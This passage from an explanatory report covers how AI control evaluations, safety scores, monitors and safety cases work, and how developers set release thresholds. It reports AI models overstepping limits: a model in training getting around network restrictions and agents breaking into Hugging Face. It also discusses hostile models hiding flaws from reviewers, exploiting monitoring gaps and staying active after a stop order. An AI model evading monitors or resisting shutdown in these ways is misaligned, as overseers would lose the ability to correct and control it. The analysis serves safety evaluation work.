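With the old monitor, safety falls by 20 percentage points, from 75% to 55%, which shows what would happen if the company installed the new model without changing its safeguards. When each model has the best monitor of its time, safety falls by only 5 points, from 75% to 70%, because the better monitor makes up for the other 15. This second comparison shows whether the company's means of control are keeping up. Publishing only the 20-point fall would make control look as if it were collapsing, but the 5-point fall alone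 would hide how much now depends on upgrading the monitor. The published experiments on scaling mix the two cases in different ways, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

| | Keep the old monitor | Use the best monitor available |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would today's safeguards still work with the new model? | Is control keeping pace with the models? |
| What changes | The overseen model and the attacks | Also the monitor, and perhaps the protocol |
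| What to report as well | Whether the testers reset the threshold, and the number of flags | Why the new monitor counts as trusted, and what it costs to run |

Suppose that at the old threshold, the monitor flagged 20 of the old model's harmless changes each week and flags 50 of the new model's. The company could keep that threshold to see what would happen on the day of the switch, or raise it until the monitor again flags 20 harmless changes a week. The two tests can give different safety scores.

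If the evaluation uses the best available monitor, the result also depends on how willing the company is to trust a new one. The company could raise its safety score by using a stronger model as the monitor with less evidence that the model can be trusted, but this would weaken the case for believing the score.

The red team has to change its attacks in both comparisons. If it reused its attacks from the old model, the safety score would not reflect the new model's greater ability. The company should report how the old attacks did, how the new ones did, and how much effort the red team spent and how much help it had each time.

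Comparing usefulness across generations needs similar care. Suppose the old untrusted model completes 80% of tasks by itself and 76% under the protocol, while the old trusted model completes 60%. For the new generation, the figures are 90%, 87% and 75%. Normalised usefulness is 80% in both cases. But using the untrusted model under the protocol added 16 percentage points over the trusted model in the old generation and adds only 12 in the new one, so the company now gains less from taking the risk. Readers can't see this from the normalised score unless the company also publishes the raw figures.

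A fixed set of tasks can also become too easy to show which model is more useful, for example if both models complete 99% of them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, points out that a test may still measure weaker models well even when the best models get nearly full marks. So the company can keep its old tasks to compare earlier models and add harder ones for later models, as long as at least two generations attempt both sets.

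*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompts and tools, so every evaluation report should include some details of how the test was run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends documenting the system's version, its environment, the task, the success criteria, and the methods testers used to get the behaviour they were studying. It also asks for the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. A report on a control evaluation should also state the audit budget and the rule for counting botched attacks.

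### What would make the score valid

A score has *construct validity* if it tracks the attribute that researchers want it to measure, which they call its *construct*. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote that researchers need to check this whenever a test stands for a quality that isn't "operationally defined". The share of planted flaws that a protocol stopped last week is operationally defined, because anyone can count them, but controllability isn't. A company that calls its score a measure of controllability therefore needs more evidence.

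*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of validity evidence. A test has content validity if its tasks cover the whole subject. Convergent evidence shows that its score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence shows that it differs from measures of something else. A test has predictive validity if its score forecasts later behaviour. Consistent scores are necessary but not enough, since a test that covers only half the subject can still give the same score every time.

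Convergent evidence will be hard to find. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) explains that researchers would normally compare a new test with one already known to be valid, but few if any AI benchmarks qualify. For control, there may be no existing test to compare with. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight. The imaginary company could instead compare its score with the results of unannounced drills, or with a second evaluation by an outside team.

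Predictive evidence is even harder to get. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception, and found none whose results clearly applied to real use. They suspect that no responsible experiment could produce such results for the most dangerous behaviour. Their review covered models up to mid-2025 and wasn't specifically about control evaluations, but these face the same obstacle, because no company can release a hostile model to its customers to find out whether the safety score was right.

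A score can be useful without showing how controllable a model is in general. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a test may respond to a meaningful change even when it is a poor general label. If 40 extra reviews a week raise model A's safety score from 50% to 75%, the company has good evidence that reviewing helps against this red team, but not that the model is "75% controllable".

### The missing likelihood of an attack

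Ziosi and colleagues follow an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A safety score leaves out the probability that the model will attack.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, make a similar complaint about safety tests in general. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the situation is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After weighting by how often people make such requests, they estimate that the model would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful or toxic requests per 100,000 queries.

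This works because researchers can count what users ask for. The chance that a model is hostile is still mostly a guess, and if testers included it in the safety score, readers could no longer tell which part of the score was measured.

The trade-off can't rank models by risk, because it omits how likely each model is to be hostile. Suppose one model has a safety score of 95% and a 20% chance of being hostile, and another has a score of 90% and a 1% chance. On an occasion when a hostile model would attack, the chance of harm is 1% with the first model and only 0.1% with the second, despite the first model's better score. Uuk and colleagues regard a model that robustly pursues its developer's aims as controllable for that reason alone. The score from a control evaluation doesn't reflect this, so it should never be the only thing a company considers when choosing between models.

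### Correction and shutdown

A protocol that blocks 95% of harmful code may still leave a company unable to switch its AI model off. If every release depended on the model, stopping it might halt the business for a week, and managers would hesitate to do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whole societies can likewise struggle to control AI long before it becomes impossible to shut down, because people have to find the dangerous process and interrupt it while keeping essential services running.

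Testers can include some of this by choosing a different harm. They could count a trial as a failure if the red team still has access to the company's systems five minutes after an engineer orders a stop. They could also measure usefulness in the hours after a shutdown, when the company has to work without the model.

Correction has to be measured separately from prevention, because it happens after something has gone wrong. Suppose one protocol blocks 75 of 100 attacks, and engineers reverse another 15 before they do damage. A second protocol blocks 80, but engineers reverse none. The second prevents more attacks, but it leaves 20 lasting harms, compared with 10 under the first. Either protocol could get the higher score on an ordinary safety measure, depending on when the testers decide that harm has occurred.

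People playing the model's part can try to keep working after a stop order, but they can't show whether retraining would remove a hostile aim, because they are only pretending to have one. Researchers would have to experiment on the model itself to find out.

### Safe because the model is weak

Chin and colleagues don't count something as control if it would have happened anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, even though the sun will rise tomorrow. Similarly, a model that can't write a working security flaw will get a high safety score with or without safeguards.

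The company can check for this by running the red team against an empty protocol and calculating

share of successful attacks prevented = 1 − (success rate with safeguards ÷ success rate without)

Suppose attacks at a weak model's level of ability succeed 5% of the time without safeguards and 4% with them. The safety score is 96%, but the safeguards prevent only 20% of the attacks that would have worked. If a strong model's attacks succeed 80% of the time without safeguards and 10% with them, the safety score is only 90%, but the safeguards prevent 87.5% of the attacks that would have worked.

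For a company deciding what to use this week, 96% is still the better figure. But protection that comes from a model's weakness won't last when the model is replaced by a more capable one, so anyone who calls the score a measure of control should also publish the result without safeguards. If safety scores across many models rose as the models' abilities fell, the scores would mostly measure weakness and so lack discriminant validity.

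### When the score becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed safety metrics are prone to this, partly because they measure harm only indirectly. For instance, halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

A company under pressure to publish a good safety score could raise its score without making its customers safer by tuning its monitor to last year's attacks, choosing a narrow definition of harm, or giving the test more engineering hours than real work gets. An outside team could prevent some of this by defining the harm, choosing the tasks, and checking the audit budget against the company's staff records.

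Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks tested only risks that the designers had specified beforehand. Control evaluations have an advantage here because a red team can invent a new attack after seeing the protocol. But comparing generations of AI systems requires keeping some attacks the same, and a monitor can learn those.

The company could keep a secret set of old attacks to track safety over time, and commission new attacks for each evaluation. Suppose safety against both sets was 75% last year. If it is now 90% against the old set and 77% against equally difficult new attacks, most of the improvement against the old set probably comes from fitting the monitor to those attacks.

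## How the scores enter decisions about training and release

To decide whether a company should use its model, somebody has to argue that the model's safety score applies to real use, and somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The argument is called a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

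### From a test result to an argument

According to Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a control evaluation supports a claim about the safeguards, not about the model's intentions. The developer still has to show that the test resembles real use.

Suppose the imaginary company makes this claim about its strict setting: if the model tries to plant a security flaw, the attempt has less than a 10% chance of reaching customers. The argument, with invented results, has five premises:

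| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The flaws counted in the test include the kinds that would hurt customers. | Records of past flaws, checked by an outside expert |
| 2. The red team's best attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. | 80 successes in 1,000 new trials |
| 3. **Weakest premise:** the model couldn't find a better attack than the red team did. | Results from a second red team, and judgement |
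| 4. The monitor treats real work as it treated the work in the test. | Separate evidence that the monitor is trustworthy |
| 5. Every real change goes through the same checks, with the same thresholds and enough staff. | Logs and unannounced drills |

The control evaluation supplies the evidence for premise 2. The other premises connect that evidence to the claim.

Premise 3 is the weakest because tests can't put an upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. If the company's model could find an attack that works 30% of the time, the claim would be false even though every number in the evaluation was correct.

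Other premises can become false after the company finishes the argument. A new threshold or the loss of two engineers would undermine premise 5, and a new model would require fresh evidence for premises 2 and 3. It helps to list such events beforehand. OpenAI's framework says the company records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

### Choosing an operating point

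To choose a setting, the company has to say what harm it is worried about, how many attempts a hostile model would get, how much risk it will tolerate and what the work is worth. The first three determine the safety score it needs. If the company keeps using the model after failed attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of harm in a year = *h* × (1 − safetyⁿ)

where *h* is the chance that the model is hostile and *n* is the number of attempts it would make in a year. If the company tolerates a yearly risk of *T*, it needs

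safety ≥ the *n*th root of (1 − *T* ÷ *h*)

For a tolerable risk of 1% a year, the required safety scores are:

| Chance that the model is hostile | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 87.1% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.95% |

The result depends heavily on a guess about how likely the model is to be hostile. If the chance is 2% and the model gets one attempt, the lenient setting is good enough. At 1%, the formula requires no safeguards, so managers who want to use the model freely could justify doing so by lowering one number that nobody can check. The bottom row avoids the guess by assuming the model is hostile, but none of the company's settings for its strong model come close to the required 99%.

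Suppose the company settles on 10% and one attempt, so it needs a score of at least 90%. Two options qualify. The strict setting has a safety score of 92% and completes 64% of the tasks, and the trusted model alone has a score of 100% and completes 60%. With 1,000 tasks a week worth $100 each, the strict setting adds 40 tasks a week, or $208,000 a year. If a successful attack would cost $10 million, the expected loss is

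10% × 8% × $10 million = $80,000 a year

The strict setting is therefore worth $128,000 a year more than the trusted model alone, before the cost of safeguards such as monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If an attack would cost $30 million instead, the expected loss would be $240,000, and the company should use the trusted model.

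If the model gets five attempts, the strict setting no longer qualifies. The company would need a better monitor or a way to stop the model before it could try again.

### No published equivalent of one in a billion

Aviation and nuclear engineers set numerical limits on risk, such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation or less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years.

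OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But its rules for accepting risk set no limit on how likely such an incident may be. They require the remaining risk to be "within acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of developers' policies, quotes similar wording from Anthropic, which asked for a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels".

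No developer seems to have published a required safety score, though a company might use one internally. OpenAI's framework comes closest with its tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier can hide flaws that survive expert review and exploit gaps in monitoring. In the third tier, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. A control evaluation could help place a model in one of these tiers, but the tier definitions contain no percentages, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

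Developers use tests of safeguards when they make decisions. Before returning a paused model to internal use in July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. This was useful evidence, but without a pass mark, readers can't tell what result would have kept the model out of use.

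There are good reasons not to copy the numbers from other industries. Suppose the imaginary company wanted planted flaws to reach customers less than once in 10,000 years. With a 10% chance of hostility and one attempt a year, it would need a safety score of 99.9%. About 3,000 trials without a successful attack would support that score. The company could afford to run them, but they would cover only attacks the red team had thought of, so premise 3 would be as weak as before. Unlike a reactor's pumps, a hostile AI system could search for the operators' blind spots. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

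A developer could still make a more modest commitment of the kind Pistillo and Stix recommend, such as a safety score of 95% against a named red team with 40 days and full knowledge of the protocol. Meeting that commitment wouldn't limit the real risk to 5%. Ziosi and colleagues note that in established risk management, organisations set the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk.

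### What the law requires and what developers have volunteered

The law covers only part of the decisions about training and release. OpenAI says its framework is designed to meet the baseline requirements of laws including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for which it documents how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes these rules as covering documents and procedures, and mentions no minimum safety score.

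Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation on 30 November 2026. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. Amodei also wants limits for models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no specific values.

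In September, the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord in which they promised to use independent outside auditors, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight is voluntary.

OpenAI's training guidelines, published the day before the accord, contain both recommendations and descriptions. They say that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI says it aspires to make this documentation a safety case.

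OpenAI's procedure is more specific than its standard of proof. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, a member of another team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If the company finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, it has to activate a plan to pause every affected run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice, according to the article.

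The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use. The guidelines also advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block a model, but the newspaper gives no figures for these.

On 18 November, OpenAI described a wider system in which a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model being aligned. Alignment becomes more important as the model gets more access to the outside world, so control evaluations are most relevant to the early stages. Once millions of people use a model, part of the argument for its safety depends on its good intentions, which a safety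 score doesn't measure.

Anthropic publishes risk reports, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted one from August. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds such reports valuable, partly because they often contain things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that legally requiring them would achieve much, since a company could easily satisfy the rules without being candid. He also asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

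METR has examined some of the same questions as an outside evaluator. It reviewed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but explicitly didn't assess the model's alignment. Tom's Guide reports that METR did the work unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

In another review, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the models improve twice as fast, a safety case's evidence that a red team can match them may go out of date in half the time.

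### Pressure to choose usefulness

Suppose the imaginary company uses its strict setting and completes 64% of its tasks, while a rival uses the moderate setting and completes 76%. Customers will quickly notice the difference in completed tasks, but they can't see that the first company stops 92% of attempts and the rival 75% unless an attack succeeds and somebody traces it to the model. Each company therefore has a reason to loosen its safeguards, even if both would prefer that neither did.

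Pressure to release models on time has affected real decisions about testing. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw messages containing the warning. David Robinson, who helped write the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, argues that the company is too busy rushing from one launch to the next to take enough care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

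The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI also reserves the option, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One careless company could therefore lower the standard for others.

The best evidence that developers sometimes put safety ahead of usefulness comes from 2026. That summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It says the security work caused great cost and delays. After a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IThome. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic then postponed the first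 stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

Six weeks is a sacrifice if American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. Yet investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

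Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can improve safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. This could work for practices that applicants can see and admire, but it is less likely to work for a review threshold that only a few people inside the company know about.

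The pauses show that competition doesn't always override safety, but they are weaker evidence that safety would prevail under greater competitive pressure. OpenAI's pauses came after security incidents or signs of dangerous new abilities. Anthropic says its delay had no such trigger, which makes it the more encouraging case, but Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Both companies kept releasing advanced models, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had already observed in August that neither was stopping. The companies attributed these decisions to incidents, new capabilities or higher standards, not to a safety score falling below a limit.

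OpenAI has proposed shared standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports. The first such test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. OpenAI accepts that a company that restrains itself voluntarily can fall behind less cautious ones, and common rules would let it keep developing stronger models without that disadvantage. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rules.

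### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see whether a company is selling a model and can read its published policies, but checking the evidence behind a decision is much harder. OpenAI wants to base its capability levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published figures for its own models. Outsiders can't verify these figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code, and its chief scientist acknowledges that they are hard to compare between companies. A published safety score would also be impossible to verify unless an outside team could repeat the attacks.

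Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with some of the access its employees have, could do this. Anthropic chose as its first the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's six-person team has four months to examine four claims and can run its own experiments. One claim is that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. The latter is close to what a control evaluation tests.

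The terms limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms. It welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

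Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with independent safety organisations. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The evidence from OpenAI's investigation isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who knows that a safety case has a weak premise may now be more reluctant to tell an evaluator.
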